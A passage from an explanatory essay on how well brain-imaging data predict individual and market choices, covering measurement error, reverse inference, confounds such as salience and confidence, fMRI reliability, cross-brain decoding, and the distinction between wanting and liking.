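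When Webb and colleagues fitted the model, the standard deviation of the measurement error was about 4.7 times that of the choice noise. Its variance was therefore about 22 times that of the choice noise, so measurement error accounted for more than 95% of the error variance in the model. After they allowed for measurement error, the estimated effect of brain activity on choice was about five times as large.

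Webb and colleagues say that 4.7 is an upper bound. Their method treats the error for each pair as independent, although two pairs that include the same good also share the error in measuring it. What the model counts as measurement error may not all be measurement error, because it includes any lasting preference that the brain data fail to explain. When Webb and colleagues repeated the calculation with the visual area that had not predicted choices, they got 4.76, almost the same figure. The estimate therefore shows how much the measurements miss but much less about why, since a noisy measurement of the right signal and a precise measurement of an irrelevant one would produce similar results.

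The correction also does little to improve individual predictions. It gives a better estimate of how strongly activity relates to choice on average, but the size of the error for a particular good is still unknown. Even the average effect it predicts is too small. The goods included five lottery tickets with a 50% chance of winning between $10 and $30, and participants consistently preferred the larger prizes to the $10 one. The uncorrected model predicted from mPFC activity that a larger prize would raise the chance of being chosen by about 2%. The corrected model predicted about 10%, still far short of a consistent preference.

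More encouragingly, participants reversed their choices less often when the two goods had produced very different levels of activity. The scanner had recorded the responses to each good separately, over about an hour, so the responses must have stayed on at least roughly the same scale during that time. Neurons that adjust their responses to whatever is on offer could have made such comparisons impossible.

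### Would a different instrument help?

The errors in this model have at least three sources. A participant may have valued a good differently during the scan than when she chose. The researchers may have picked the wrong voxels. And fMRI is a noisy way to measure neural activity. Implanted electrodes would mainly help with the last problem. Even a perfect recording would give poor predictions if it came from the wrong neurons or if the participant's preferences had changed since it was made. Repeating measurements reduces random errors, but halving their standard deviation takes four times as many viewings.

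Some reported EEG accuracies are far higher than any from fMRI. In *How We Choose One over Another*, Bhushan, Saha and colleagues (2012) showed people two computer-generated faces in sequence and asked which person they would rather approach and talk to. They used the first second of the EEG response to the second face to predict the choice, with 74.3% accuracy when they pooled data from 17 participants and 91.4% when they fitted a separate model to each person.

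These figures are probably too high. Each participant completed only 39 trials, and Bhushan and colleagues set aside a fifth of them, about eight, to test the model. For each trial, they could choose from 7,680 measurements (six frequency bands at 64 electrodes in 20 time windows). They ranked these by how well they separated chosen from rejected faces, then added them to the model until its accuracy on the test data stopped improving. Because they used the test data to build the model, its accuracy on those data could partly reflect chance. They averaged the results over ten random splits of the data, but this doesn't solve the problem if they selected measurements the same way in each split. They mention an earlier attempt to predict people's preferences between drinks from single trials, which was right only 53.57% of the time.

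### Price tags, star ratings and asking people

Brain activity can predict choices better than a coin flip but less well than other available information. Webb and colleagues compared their brain data with each good's price and average Amazon star rating, which anyone could look up. With a model fitted separately to each participant, activity in the mPFC predicted 60.3% of choices. Price and stars predicted 65.4%. Combining all three predicted 71.0%, so the brain data improved on price and stars alone.

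The gain makes sense, because price and star ratings are the same for everyone, while brain activity can reflect one person's taste. But some of the accuracy from the brain data came from allowing higher activity to count as a sign of lower preference in three of the participants, which is hard to reconcile with a value signal that works the same way in everyone. The percentages also measure how well the models fit the choices used to build them, although Webb and colleagues say the results held up on data they had set aside. They estimate that the original dataset cost roughly $50,000 to produce.

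A tougher test is to compare brain activity with what people say about their own preferences. In *When Brain Beats Behavior*, Genevsky, Yoon and Knutson (2017) scanned 30 people as they decided whether to help fund 36 documentary films on the crowdfunding website Kickstarter. Each participant had $5 to spend, and one randomly selected decision counted for real. A model based on participants' ratings, including how much they liked each project, predicted 86.4% of their decisions, while activity in a few regions chosen in advance predicted 57.8%. Adding the brain data to the ratings did not improve the predictions (85.7%). However, participants gave their ratings after deciding, and agreeing to fund a film may have made them more inclined to say they liked it.

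Ito, Yoshida and colleagues (2020), in *The role of the ventromedial prefrontal cortex in automatic formation of impression*, avoided this problem by collecting ratings first. They analyzed data from 40 people who lay in a scanner and looked at photographs of people they would soon meet at speed-dating events. Participants rated the faces right after the scan. Several days later they talked with each person for three minutes, and at the end of the event they chose the ones they would like to talk to more.

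Participants' ratings predicted these choices, but activity in the vmPFC and ventral striatum did not. The vmPFC did carry a value signal, as its activity rose with how much participants liked the face they were looking at. Ito and colleagues note that earlier studies had used brain activity to forecast whom people would later like, so the question remains open. With 2,299 observations, their results rule out a large effect of brain activity but not a small one.

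Brain activity can track liking, and liking can predict choice, even when activity predicts choice poorly. Suppose activity correlates with liking at 0.2, and liking correlates with the later choice at 0.3. If activity is related to the choice only through liking, its correlation with the choice is 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06, which a study could easily miss. The three-minute conversation also gave participants information that no scan could have picked up beforehand.

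### Forecasting a market from thirty brains

Genevsky, Yoon and Knutson also tested whether they could use their volunteers' brain activity to forecast which films would reach their funding targets on Kickstarter, where the outcome depended on thousands of strangers over the following weeks. Half of the 36 projects reached their target. The volunteers' own choices and ratings forecast these outcomes with 52.9% accuracy, which was not significantly better than chance. Forecasts based on activity in the chosen brain regions were 59.1% accurate, and those from a model using the whole brain were 67% accurate. The nucleus accumbens was the only one of the chosen regions whose activity was significantly associated with success. Activity in the mPFC had helped to predict the volunteers' own choices, but it did not help to predict which projects were funded.

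| What the models predicted | Ordinary data | Brain data | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choices between consumer goods (Webb and colleagues) | 65.4% | 60.3% | 71.0% |
| Volunteers' funding decisions (Genevsky and colleagues) | 86.4% | 57.8% | 85.7% |
| Funding outcomes on Kickstarter (Genevsky and colleagues) | 52.9% | 59.1% | 56.5% |

Brain activity could predict the choices of a crowd of strangers better than those of the person in the scanner, partly because forecasters can average over people. We can think of a person's response to a film as the sum of the film's general appeal, which is the same for everyone, and everything else, including her own tastes and the noise in the scan. Suppose that general appeal has a variance of 1 across films, and everything else has a variance of 9. General appeal makes up only 10% of the variance in one person's responses. If we average over 30 people,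 the variance of everything else falls to 9/30 = 0.3, and general appeal makes up 1/1.3, or 77%, of the variance in the average response. A market also averages over people, so its outcome depends mostly on general appeal.

Smith and colleagues averaged across all 27 participants to predict how much the group would like new snacks. These predictions were better than their predictions for individuals, even counting only the individuals for whom their method worked. They had moderate success when they fitted the model to one group and applied it to another.

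Averaging can't be the whole explanation, because it should also improve predictions based on volunteers' choices and ratings. Genevsky and colleagues argue that the brain data did better because some components of a decision are more widely shared than others. On their account, the accumbens is involved in a person's first emotional reaction, and the mPFC is involved in combining that reaction with other considerations, such as risk and timing. If emotional reactions vary less from person to person than the other considerations do, a volunteer's initial reaction will predict the market better than her final choice.

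The evidence for this is suggestive but thin. A second experiment, with 32 new volunteers and 36 projects, gave similar results, with 55.8% accuracy from behaviour and 61.1% from brain activity. However, 22 of the 36 projects failed, so predicting failure every time would also have been 61.1% accurate. A separate analysis in the same experiment provides better support, as it again found a significant association between accumbens activity and success.

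In the first experiment, the type of picture used to advertise a project was a simpler predictor of success. Of the projects whose main picture showed a face, 83% succeeded, compared with 50% of those with a text image and 17% of those with a picture of a place. The three types were equally common, so predicting success for faces, failure for places and guessing at random for text would have been right about 72% of the time, which is better than the whole-brain model. We only know this rule with hindsight, and it might fail on other projects. Genevsky and colleagues also accounted for picture type when they tested the accumbens, and the association remained. Still, the comparison shows how easily a simple feature of a product can predict success as well as a brain scan when there are only 36 cases.

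Other researchers have reported forecasting different markets from brain activity. *A framework for application of consumer neuroscience in pro-environmental behavior change interventions* cites work by Venkatraman and colleagues that compared several kinds of measurement and found that activity in reward areas such as the ventral striatum was most closely related to shopping behaviour across the population. Genevsky and colleagues mention one study that used activity in the accumbens to forecast song downloads and another that used activity in the mPFC to forecast the number of calls to a helpline after health advertisements. The helpline result doesn't fit neatly with the idea that the accumbens carries the shared part of a decision and the mPFC the personal part.

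Even a perfect market forecast would be little help in learning what any one person wants. Averaging across people improves the forecast by removing individual tastes, which are needed to learn a particular person's preferences.

### A weak signal that can keep people honest

A signal that is right only 60% of the time could be very useful in at least one case, which is funding public goods. These are things like a park or a flood barrier that benefit everyone in a community, whether or not they helped to pay. A community should build a park if it is worth more to the residents in total than it costs. But if residents who value the park more have to pay more, they have a reason to claim that they hardly care about it. Economists call this the free-rider problem. They have proved that if the organizers don't know what the good is worth to each person, no scheme can always make the best decision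 for the group and also guarantee that everyone gains more than they pay.

*Using Neural Measures of Economic Value to Solve the Public Goods Free-Rider Problem* (Krajbich, Camerer and colleagues, 2009) showed that brain scans could get around this result in the laboratory. The researchers trained a decoder to classify how much a public good was worth to each participant. According to Webb and colleagues, it was right 60% of the time. That would be far too inaccurate to decide what each person should pay. The researchers instead used the signal to encourage people to report their values truthfully, according to IGERT, the research training programme in which Krajbich was a trainee.

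A simplified example shows how this can work. Suppose a resident can save $10 by pretending that she doesn't care about the park. The organizers ask her what it is worth to her, scan her, and then pay her $24 if her answer matches the scan or fine her $36 if it doesn't. If she tells the truth, her answer will match 60% of the time, and on average she will gain

0.6 × $24 − 0.4 × $36 = $0

If she lies, her answer will match only 40% of the time, and on average she will gain

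0.4 × $24 − 0.6 × $36 = −$12

Lying saves her $10 but costs her $12, so she is better off telling the truth. Since honest residents break even on average, the scheme doesn't make the park a bad deal for them.

The scan only has to be more likely to match a true answer than a false one, but the less accurate it is, the larger the payment and fine must be. To outweigh a $10 gain from lying at 60% accuracy, the payment must be more than $20 and the fine more than $30. At 55%, they must be more than about $45 and $55, and at 50% no amount will work. The example also assumes that residents understand the odds, can't fool the scanner, and care only about their average gain. At 60% accuracy, honest residents would still pay the fine 40% of the time, which many people would find hard to accept.

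In a Caltech article, Antonio Rangel, one of the researchers, suggests that instead of holding a vote on whether to fund a new highway, a government could scan a random sample of the people who would benefit and see whether it was worth the money. This would be much harder than checking people's answers because the government would also need to convert brain activity into dollars. Averaging over a large sample would remove random errors, but not any bias in that conversion.

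The usual value signals may also not appear for public goods of this size. *The Measurement of Subjective Value and Its Relation to Contingent Valuation* describes an experiment on large environmental proposals, whose value economists normally have to estimate from surveys. The researchers found no clear correlation between what participants said the proposals were worth and activity in the brain's valuation areas. One explanation they offer is that participants may have reached their answers in different ways, so no single pattern appeared across the group.

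## Why is it hard to tell what a brain signal stands for?

If the brain's valuation areas had responded to those environmental proposals, the researchers would still have had to work out what the response meant. A region that becomes active when people want something may also become active when they are surprised, unsure or concentrating. Researchers have to tell these causes apart to learn what a person values, even though they could ignore the difference when forecasting sales.

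### Reasoning backwards from a scan

Most imaging experiments go from mind to brain. Researchers give people a task that involves reward, for example, and see which regions respond. *Reverse inference* goes from brain to mind, using activity in a region to conclude that a mental process occurred. *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?* (Poldrack, 2006) gives examples. In one study, people playing an economic game could punish players who had betrayed them. Activity in the dorsal striatum rose when they did, and because earlier studies had linked the striatum to reward, the researchers inferred that punishing was rewarding. In another, the striatum of rats was more active when they suckled their pups than when they received cocaine, and the researchers concluded that suckling was more rewarding.

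These arguments don't work as deductions. Rain makes grass wet, but wet grass doesn't prove that it rained. Poldrack therefore treats reverse inference as a question of probability and applies Bayes' rule:

P(R | A) = P(A | R) × P(R) / [P(A | R) × P(R) + P(A | not R) × P(not R)]

Here R means that the task involves reward, and A means that the region is active. P(R) is the *prior*, the probability we gave to reward before seeing the scan, and P(R | A) is the probability we should give it after seeing that the region is active.

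Suppose a brain region is active in 70% of tasks that involve reward and 30% of tasks that don't. If half of all tasks involve reward, activity in the region raises the probability of reward from 50% to 70%. If only a tenth of tasks involve reward, activity raises the probability from 10% to about 21%. Out of 1,000 tasks, the region would be active in 70 of the 100 that involve reward and 270 of the 900 that don't, so only 70 of the 340 active cases would involve reward.

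The scan provides the same amount of evidence in both cases. Activity is about 2.3 times as likely with reward as without it (70% versus 30%). This ratio, the *Bayes factor*, multiplies the odds of reward whatever the prior was. By a common convention, a Bayes factor below 3 is weak evidence and one above 10 is strong. To provide strong evidence of reward, a region that responds to 70% of reward tasks would have to respond to fewer than 7% of other tasks.

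Poldrack used real data to estimate the Bayes factor for Broca's area, a region in the left frontal lobe that textbooks associate with language. The data came from BrainMap, a database that then held 3,222 experimental comparisons from 749 papers. The region was active in 166 of the 869 comparisons that involved language (19%) and 199 of the 2,353 that didn't (8%), which again gives a Bayes factor of about 2.3. Most of the comparisons that activated the region didn't involve language. Smaller regions gave stronger evidence, with a Bayes factor of 4.5 for a cube of brain 4 mm wide and 1.7 for one 40 mm wide.

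Poldrack points out that behaviour has the same weakness. People can buy something because they like it, out of habit or by mistake, so an observer who infers a preference from a purchase is also reasoning backwards. Brain data might still help if they rule out some of these explanations, but they need interpreting just as choices do.

### Staying within one task, or pooling thousands

The prior and the Bayes factor both depend on the task. *Reverse inference is not a fallacy per se* (Hutzler, 2014), the best-known defence of reverse inference, relies on this. If we know what the person is doing, we don't need to consider everything that could activate the region. Suppose everyone in a study is deciding whether to eat a snack, and a region responds on 70% of trials when they want it and 10% when they don't. The Bayes factor is then 7, even if the same region also responds to music and mental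 arithmetic. If the prior probability that the person wants the snack is 50%, activity in the region raises it to 87.5%.

Poldrack (2013) replied in *Is reverse inference a fallacy?* when the article first appeared online. He accepted its analysis and said he had never called reverse inference wholly fallacious, but he objected that researchers rarely use it this way. They usually turn to it when a task is new and they don't know what to expect, so data from the same task don't exist.

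Both points matter for learning values. Hutzler's defence applies to a decoder fitted and tested on choices between snacks, because it stays within one task, but not to a headset worn all day, when the wearer might be shopping, arguing or looking for her keys.

In *Abductive Reasoning in Cognitive Neuroscience*, Calzavarini and Cevolani distinguish weak from strong reverse inference. Weak reverse inference uses brain activity to suggest a hypothesis worth testing, while strong reverse inference treats the activity as a reason to accept the hypothesis. A Bayes factor of 2.3 may be enough for a researcher choosing the next experiment, but an AI system that acts on what it infers a person wants is relying on the strong form. Even the best explanation a researcher has considered may be wrong, because the researcher may not have considered the true one.

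One remedy is to estimate Bayes factors from far more data. Neurosynth, an automated database, collects the brain coordinates that papers report and links them to terms in the text. According to undated slides from the Poldrack Lab, it held 5,809 papers and included 84% of the coordinates in a hand-compiled comparison database. Its classifier can estimate which of two or more terms, such as "reward" and "pain", is most likely to apply to a new pattern of activity.

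The classifier treats every voxel as independent evidence. Suppose ten neighbouring voxels are all active, each with a Bayes factor of 7/3, and the prior for reward is one tenth. The probability of reward would be over 99% if the voxels were independent, but 21% if they all carried the same information. Neighbouring voxels are usually closer to the second case, so the classifier's probabilities can be much too extreme, although its ranking of the terms may still be useful.

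The labels are also a problem. BrainMap sorted studies of cognition under headings like "attention", "language" and "memory", which are much broader than the processes psychologists want to identify. Neurosynth takes its labels from the text of the papers. If researchers write "reward" whenever they see activity in the striatum, the database will count their reverse inferences as evidence that the two are linked.

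Later projects used better inputs. *Atlases of cognition with large-scale human brain mapping* (Varoquaux, Schwartz and colleagues, 2018) combined many experiments to map which brain regions go with which mental processes, and *Comprehensive decoding mental processes from Web repositories of functional brain images* used brain images that researchers had shared online. A decoder fitted to many processes at once has to find activity that distinguishes them, which ordinary brain mapping doesn't require. But it can only identify processes in its training data, and few experiments have labels as specific as "wants this but would rather not".

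### What rises and falls with value

A snack that someone badly wants also attracts their attention, raises their arousal and prepares their hand to reach for it. *Challenges of Interpreting Frontal Neurons during Value-Based Decision-Making* (Wallis and Rich, 2011) warns that rewards have widespread effects on neural activity, including activity that plays no direct part in a decision. *The problem with value* (O'Doherty, 2014) adds that a supposed value signal may instead represent which outcome is coming, or reflect changes in the body, such as a faster heartbeat.

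Researchers have studied *salience* more than any other confound. Salience is how important something is to a person, whether good or bad. In an experiment with only attractive snacks, the best snack is also the most salient, so value and salience rise together. Litt, Plassmann and colleagues separated them by adding food that people disliked (*Dissociating Valuation and Saliency Signals during Decision-Making*, 2011).

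They scanned 20 people, who had eaten at most a light meal in the previous four hours, while showing them pictures of 60 foods. Half were foods that most people like, such as crisps and chocolate bars, and half were foods that most people don't, such as liverwurst and baby food. Participants had two seconds to say whether they wanted to eat each one at the end. One randomly selected answer counted for real, so anyone who had said yes to liverwurst might have had to eat it. The researchers turned each answer into two numbers:

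| Answer | Value | Salience |
|---|---|---|
| Strong no | −2 | 2 |
| No | −1 | 1 |
| Yes | 1 | 1 |
| Strong yes | 2 | 2 |

Value and salience are identical in the bottom two rows, so a study that uses only attractive snacks can't tell them apart. Across all four rows, their correlation is zero if each answer is equally common. A region that tracks value should become steadily more active from "strong no" to "strong yes", while one that tracks salience should follow a U shape.

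Activity in the medial OFC, which is part of the vmPFC, rose steadily with value and showed no significant effect of salience. Several areas involved in movement, vision and bodily sensation followed the U shape. The ventral striatum tracked both. The statistical threshold was lenient and the sample small, but *Distributed neural representation of saliency controlled value and category during anticipation* (Zhang, Fanning and colleagues, 2017) found the same difference between the vmPFC and the ventral striatum using very different kinds of outcomes. Its 18 participants rated shapes that predicted winning money, losing money, seeing a pleasant face or getting an electric shock.

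The vmPFC is therefore a better candidate for a value signal than the ventral striatum. If a region added value and salience in equal parts, the four answers in the table would produce activity of 0, 0, 2 and 4. An observer could rank the foods a person likes but couldn't tell mild dislike from disgust. The result also makes the Kickstarter forecasts harder to interpret, because they relied partly on the nucleus accumbens, which is in the ventral striatum. A film project might activate this region and attract funding merely because it is striking.

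The two experiments gave different results for another region, the rostral anterior cingulate, just above the vmPFC. Litt and colleagues found that it tracked value, while Zhang and colleagues found that it mainly tracked salience. The peaks they reported were more than a centimetre apart, so these may be two neighbouring areas with the same name.

*Confidence* is harder to separate from value. People tend to be surest about the things they love or hate and least sure about those in between, so confidence follows a U shape, as salience does. Zhang and colleagues calculated salience as the squared distance of a rating from the middle of the scale. *Subjective value then confidence in human ventromedial prefrontal cortex* (Shapiro and Grafton, 2020) used a similar quadratic curve for confidence. If a brain region's activity follows this curve, researchers can't tell from the curve alone whether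 the region tracks salience or confidence.

Timing can help separate value from confidence. Shapiro and Grafton scanned 28 people as they considered offers that combined money with a painful shock. Activity in the vmPFC tracked an offer's subjective value, but not participants' confidence, while they were weighing it, and this reversed when they committed to a decision. An observer who measured a few seconds too late could mistake a person who is very sure that she wants to refuse for one who is very keen to accept. However, *Social Information Is Integrated into Value and Confidence Judgments* reports a single cluster in the medial prefrontal cortex that tracked both how much people liked an item and how confident they were in that rating at the same time. *Confidence modulates exploration and exploitation in value-based learning* suggests that vmPFC activity in an earlier experiment on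 snack choices may mainly have reflected confidence.

Attention can change the value signal. Lim, O'Doherty and Rangel (2011), in *The decision value computations in the vmPFC and striatum*, concluded that activity in these regions reflects the value of the option a person is looking at relative to the other option. If a woman values an apple at 4 and a biscuit at 1, the signal might be +3 while she looks at the apple and −3 while she looks at the biscuit, although her preference hasn't changed. To interpret the signal, an observer would need to know where she was looking. By contrast, Zhang, Xie and Yang (2022), in *Reward salience but not spatial attention dominates the value representation*, trained two monkeys to attend to one of two pictures that they had learned to associate with different amounts of juice. Responses in the orbitofrontal cortex (OFC) mostly reflected the picture associated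 with more juice, whichever one the monkeys were attending to.

For years, many papers took activity in the anterior cingulate as a sign of mental conflict, but *When fixing problems kills personal development* explains that physical or mental effort activates the same area even without conflict. Effort can also confuse studies of value, because choosing between two equally good snacks is harder than choosing between a good one and a bad one. Familiarity could confuse them too, because people have usually eaten their favourite snacks many times, so a response to familiar pictures would also rise with liking. Researchers can ask how familiar each item is and adjust for the answers, but the adjustment depends on how accurate those ratings are.

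### What a decoder may have learned

A decoder that uses many voxels at once still has these problems. It uses whatever predicts the labels, so it may simply recognize a snack that the person has chosen before.

The usual safeguard is to test the decoder on items that were not used to fit it. Smith and colleagues did this with their snacks, and they criticize earlier studies that fitted and tested their models on the same goods. A decoder that has memorized the response to crisps has no stored response for a new item such as dried mango, so it has to rely on something the new item shares with the old ones.

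A decoder that predicts preferences could still be detecting a property other than value. If a participant likes chocolate, the decoder could learn to detect brown food and do well on chocolate bars it has never seen. Success is more convincing when the new items differ more from the ones used in training. Zhang and colleagues cite two studies in which patterns in the vmPFC predicted value or preferences across different categories of goods. Both studies used only rewards, so the patterns could have reflected salience, meaning how strongly an item draws attention, whether it is good or bad. If a decoder trained on snacks and money correctly ranked a mild shock above a severe one, that would be much stronger evidence that it detects value, because the severe shock is more salient.

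In Zhang and colleagues' data, average activity in the vmPFC rose with value and did not distinguish between the four kinds of outcome. But the fine pattern of activity across its voxels carried information about the kind of outcome, as did the pattern in the ventral striatum. Restricting a decoder to a "value area" therefore doesn't stop it from using an item's identity.

It is also tempting to look at which voxels a decoder relies on and conclude that they represent value. This can go badly wrong, as a small example shows. Suppose that one voxel measures value plus some noise from the scanner, and another measures only the same noise:

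x₁ = value + noise

x₂ = noise

score = x₁ − x₂ = value

The decoder works perfectly and gives both voxels equally large weights, but the second voxel contains no information about value. It only helps the decoder cancel the noise. *How machine learning is shaping cognitive neuroimaging* makes the related point that a decoder's accuracy tests the model as a whole and doesn't show which variables contribute to it.

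Even when a voxel carries information about value, the rest of the brain may not use it. A doctor can diagnose a fever from flushed cheeks, but the flush doesn't cause the fever. Anyone who claims that a decoder has found what a person really wants therefore needs causal evidence, like that from stimulating the OFC in monkeys, and must also address the dispute over whether neurons encode value at all.

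### How reliable are the measurements?

These problems would remain with a perfect scanner, and real scanners add others. In 2020, Elliott and colleagues asked whether common fMRI tasks give the same person similar results on different occasions. They used the intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from stable differences between people:

reliability = Var(person) / (Var(person) + Var(error))

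A meta-analysis of 90 experiments with 1,008 participants gave an average reliability of 0.397. In two other datasets, in which people did the same tasks twice, reliability in the brain regions of interest ranged from 0.067 to 0.485. Psychologists usually want at least 0.6, and doctors making decisions about individual patients want more.

Low reliability weakens the correlations that researchers observe. Suppose a brain response has a true correlation of 0.3 with generosity, and a questionnaire measures generosity with a reliability of 0.8. If the scan has a reliability of 0.4, the expected observed correlation is 0.3 × √(0.4 × 0.8), or about 0.17.

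Elliott and colleagues were studying differences between people, and a task can be unreliable for that purpose but still work well for others. If a picture of food produces nearly the same response in everyone, Var(person) is close to zero and so is the reliability, even though the effect appears in every scan. Learning one person's preferences depends instead on whether her brain responds similarly to the same snack each time. Webb and colleagues estimated something closer to this and found large measurement errors. Kragel and colleagues replied to Elliott's team in 2021 that measures combining many voxels can be much more reliable than the average activity of one region. This is encouraging for decoders, which combine voxels in this way.

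The results also depend on who analyses the data. In a study published in 2020, Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues gave 70 teams the same scans of 108 people accepting or rejecting gambles with a possible gain and a possible loss. The teams tested nine hypotheses, answering yes or no to each, and no two teams analysed the data in the same way.

One hypothesis was that activity in the vmPFC would rise with the size of the possible gain, which is one of the most basic predictions in neuroeconomics. In one of the two groups of participants, 37% of the teams reported that it did, while 84% supported the prediction that activity there would fall as possible losses grew. Only about 6% supported the three hypotheses about the amygdala. On average across all nine hypotheses, a fifth of the teams disagreed with the majority.

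The teams disagreed less than their verdicts suggest. Most teams' maps of the brain were quite similar before they applied a threshold for significance, and a small difference in a map can turn a "yes" into a "no". Pooling the maps also produced clearer evidence of activity than the separate verdicts did. Researchers can build a decoder without a yes-or-no verdict about each region, and they can test it on new choices. But a team that tries several ways of processing the data and reports only the most accurate one will still exaggerate how well its decoder works.

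### How many people does it take?

Linking brains to lasting traits requires much larger samples. In 2022, Marek and colleagues looked for correlations between brain measures and things like cognitive ability and mental health in data from about 50,000 people, and concluded that reliable studies of this kind need thousands of participants. The typical correlation was about 0.01, and the largest that replicated was 0.16. The typical imaging study at the time had about 25 participants. At that size, the 99% margin of error around a correlation is about 0.5 in either direction, so a study could easily report a strong relationship where there is almost none. With 2,500 people, the margin shrinks to about 0.05.

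Other researchers thought this conclusion was too sweeping. Spisak, Bingel and Wager replied in 2023 that models combining many brain measures can produce replicable results for some traits with samples of 75 to 500 people, if researchers estimate the models' accuracy on data not used to fit them. Gratton, Nelson and Gordon had suggested in 2022 that researchers could also collect much more data from each person or study changes within a person. Many snack experiments already compare options within a person, so their small samples are less worrying than the figure of 0.01 suggests. The figure is a greater concern for studies that scan a few dozen people to find brain differences linked to traits such as honesty or ambition.

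### From one brain to another

If each person needs her own decoder, she has to make many choices in a scanner before it can predict what she wants. A decoder fitted to other people would avoid this, but it usually does worse. Brains fold differently, so the same function can be several millimetres away in another person. Even after software has matched the folds, the fine pattern of activity within a region varies from person to person. Researchers can blur the images until the regions overlap, but this also blurs the patterns that decoders use. Changing the scanner or the task makes decoding harder still. *Decoding brain activity using a large-scale probabilistic functional-anatomical atlas of human cognition* found little evidence in 2017 that narrowly trained decoders could generalize to new research sites, experimental designs and groups of people.

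Suppose two voxels read (3, 1) when Anna sees something she wants and (1, 3) when she sees something she doesn't. A decoder that subtracts the second voxel's reading from the first's gives +2 for things she wants and −2 for things she doesn't. In Ben's brain the two patterns are reversed, so the same decoder gives −2 for things he wants and gets every choice wrong. Swapping his two readings before subtracting would correct the error.

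*Hyperalignment* does this for hundreds of voxels. Anna and Ben watch the same film, and each person's data become a matrix X with a row for every moment and a column for every voxel. The method then finds the rotation R that brings Ben's matrix as close as possible to Anna's:

minimize ‖X_Anna − X_Ben R‖²

Once researchers have rotated Ben's data, they can try a decoder fitted to Anna's data on his. Haxby and colleagues introduced the method in 2011, using brain activity from people watching *Raiders of the Lost Ark*. They used other people's brain activity to identify which short segment of the film someone was watching, and were correct about 70% of the time, compared with about a third of the time when they matched people's brains only by anatomy.

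Preferences are a harder case than films because the method relies on people responding to the same thing in the same way. Suppose Anna and Ben have identically organized brains but opposite tastes. When they watch a scene that she loves and he hates, her voxels read (3, 1) and his read (1, 3). These are the same numbers as before, so the method may again swap his voxels, and the decoder will then indicate that he loves the scene. To preserve the difference in taste, researchers would have to align the two brains using material that both people value similarly, or check the result against labelled choices from Ben.

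Newer methods need less data from each person. In 2024, Scotti and colleagues trained a model, MindEye2, on several people's brain responses to photographs and then adapted it to a new person with one hour of scanning. Earlier models had used up to 40 hours. MindEye2 reconstructs recognizable versions of the pictures the person is looking at. Researchers have extended this approach with *brain foundation models*, which they train on large collections of recordings and then adapt to a particular brain or task. In 2025, Wang and colleagues published one trained on recordings from the visual cortex of several mice. It predicted how neurons would respond to new kinds of video, and adapting it to a new mouse took relatively little data.

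These models have made decoders and predictions of brain responses easier to transfer, mainly for perception. When a person views a photograph, the photograph provides an exact label for the brain response, and everyone can look at the same one. A subjective value has no such external check, and it may differ between two people or change after a meal. According to Donoso, brain foundation models typically focus on specific phenomena, such as the firing of neurons, and training AI models on brain data remains largely unexplored for high-level cognitive functions. For value, the most relevant result is still that of Smith and colleagues, who had moderate success applying a model from one group to another, using group averages rather than individuals.

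## Which choice, feeling or statement should count as the true preference?

Even if researchers could decode anything in a person's brain without error, they would still have to decide what to look for. Suppose a smoker who has been trying to quit for years badly wants a cigarette after lunch and smokes one. She barely enjoys it, and afterward she regrets it. A perfect decoder could detect the craving, the faint pleasure and the regret, but researchers would reach different conclusions about whether she prefers to smoke depending on which of these they used.

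Research on subjective value often conflates how pleasant something is, what it is worth, and how much effort a person would make to get it. *Economic value in the Brain*, a meta-analysis of auction experiments, points out that the term can cover any of these because researchers estimate subjective value in several ways.

### Wanting without liking

Neuroscientists used to think that dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, produced the pleasure of rewards. Kent Berridge, a psychologist at the University of Michigan, came to doubt this after experiments on rats. *Lateral hypothalamus, nucleus accumbens, and ventral pallidum roles in eating and hunger* explains that how much a rat eats is a poor measure of its pleasure, because eating also depends on the motivation to approach food. Berridge and his colleagues instead put solutions directly into rats' mouths and watched their faces. Rats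 lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones, much as human babies do.

*The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (Robinson and Berridge, 2024) describes rats that had lost 98 to 99% of the dopamine in the striatum. These rats never ate, drank or pursued any other reward of their own accord, yet they still licked their lips as usual at a sweet taste. They could also learn to dislike that taste, so their expressions were more than a fixed reflex. When researchers stimulated the dopamine system in other rats, the animals pursued food more eagerly, but their faces showed no extra pleasure.

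Berridge calls these two processes "wanting" and "liking", in quotation marks because he doesn't use the words in quite their usual sense. "Wanting" is an urge, often set off by a cue such as the sight of a lighter, and it can conflict with a considered wish, such as to quit smoking. "Liking" is a reaction to pleasure that researchers can observe, and it usually but not necessarily comes with a conscious feeling.

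Some human evidence fits this distinction. Parkinson's disease depletes dopamine, but Robinson and Berridge report that patients still give normal ratings to sugar and milkshakes. *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* reports that L-DOPA, a drug that raises dopamine levels, does not increase ordinary people's ratings of pleasure. Pleasure seems to depend more on the brain's opioids. In *Hedonic processing in humans is mediated by an opioidergic mechanism*, Buchel, Miedl and Sprenger (2018) found that a drug that blocks opioid receptors reduced people's pleasure in looking at erotic pictures. The drug also reduced activity in several reward areas when the pictures appeared, but not while people were anticipating them.

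The separation between wanting and liking may not be complete. In 2019, Ferreri and colleagues found that L-DOPA increased the pleasure people took in music, while a drug that blocks dopamine receptors reduced it. Dopamine may therefore contribute to some pleasures, at least indirectly.

Nguyen and Berridge (2025) report an extreme case in *Wanting what hurts*. They put rats in a chamber with a metal rod that gave electric shocks, and used light to stimulate specific neurons in the amygdala whenever a rat came within 2 cm of the rod. Control rats touched the rod a few times and then avoided it, receiving about two shocks per session. Rats that received the stimulation got about 14. They also climbed over a barrier to reach the rod, but mostly lost interest once the researchers turned the light off.

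About 40% of these rats would not work to receive the stimulation on its own but were still strongly attracted to the rod, which is evidence against the explanation that the stimulation was pleasant enough to make up for the shocks. It is harder to rule out that the stimulation made the shocks less frightening, because the stimulated rats tried far less often to bury the rod in bedding, as rats do to defend themselves against a threat. Robinson and Berridge maintain that the shocks stayed unpleasant. If they are right, an inverse reinforcement learning algorithm that assumed the rats planned rationally would infer from their behaviour that they valued something that only hurt them.

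### Electrodes that patients kept pressing

Some psychiatric patients have been able to switch on electrodes implanted in their own brains. In the 1960s and 1970s, the psychiatrist Robert Heath implanted electrodes in a young man known as B-19 to treat his depression and, unethically, to change his sexual orientation. B-19 pressed the button avidly, and Heath reported that the stimulation gave him feelings of pleasure. Textbooks came to describe such devices as pleasure electrodes.

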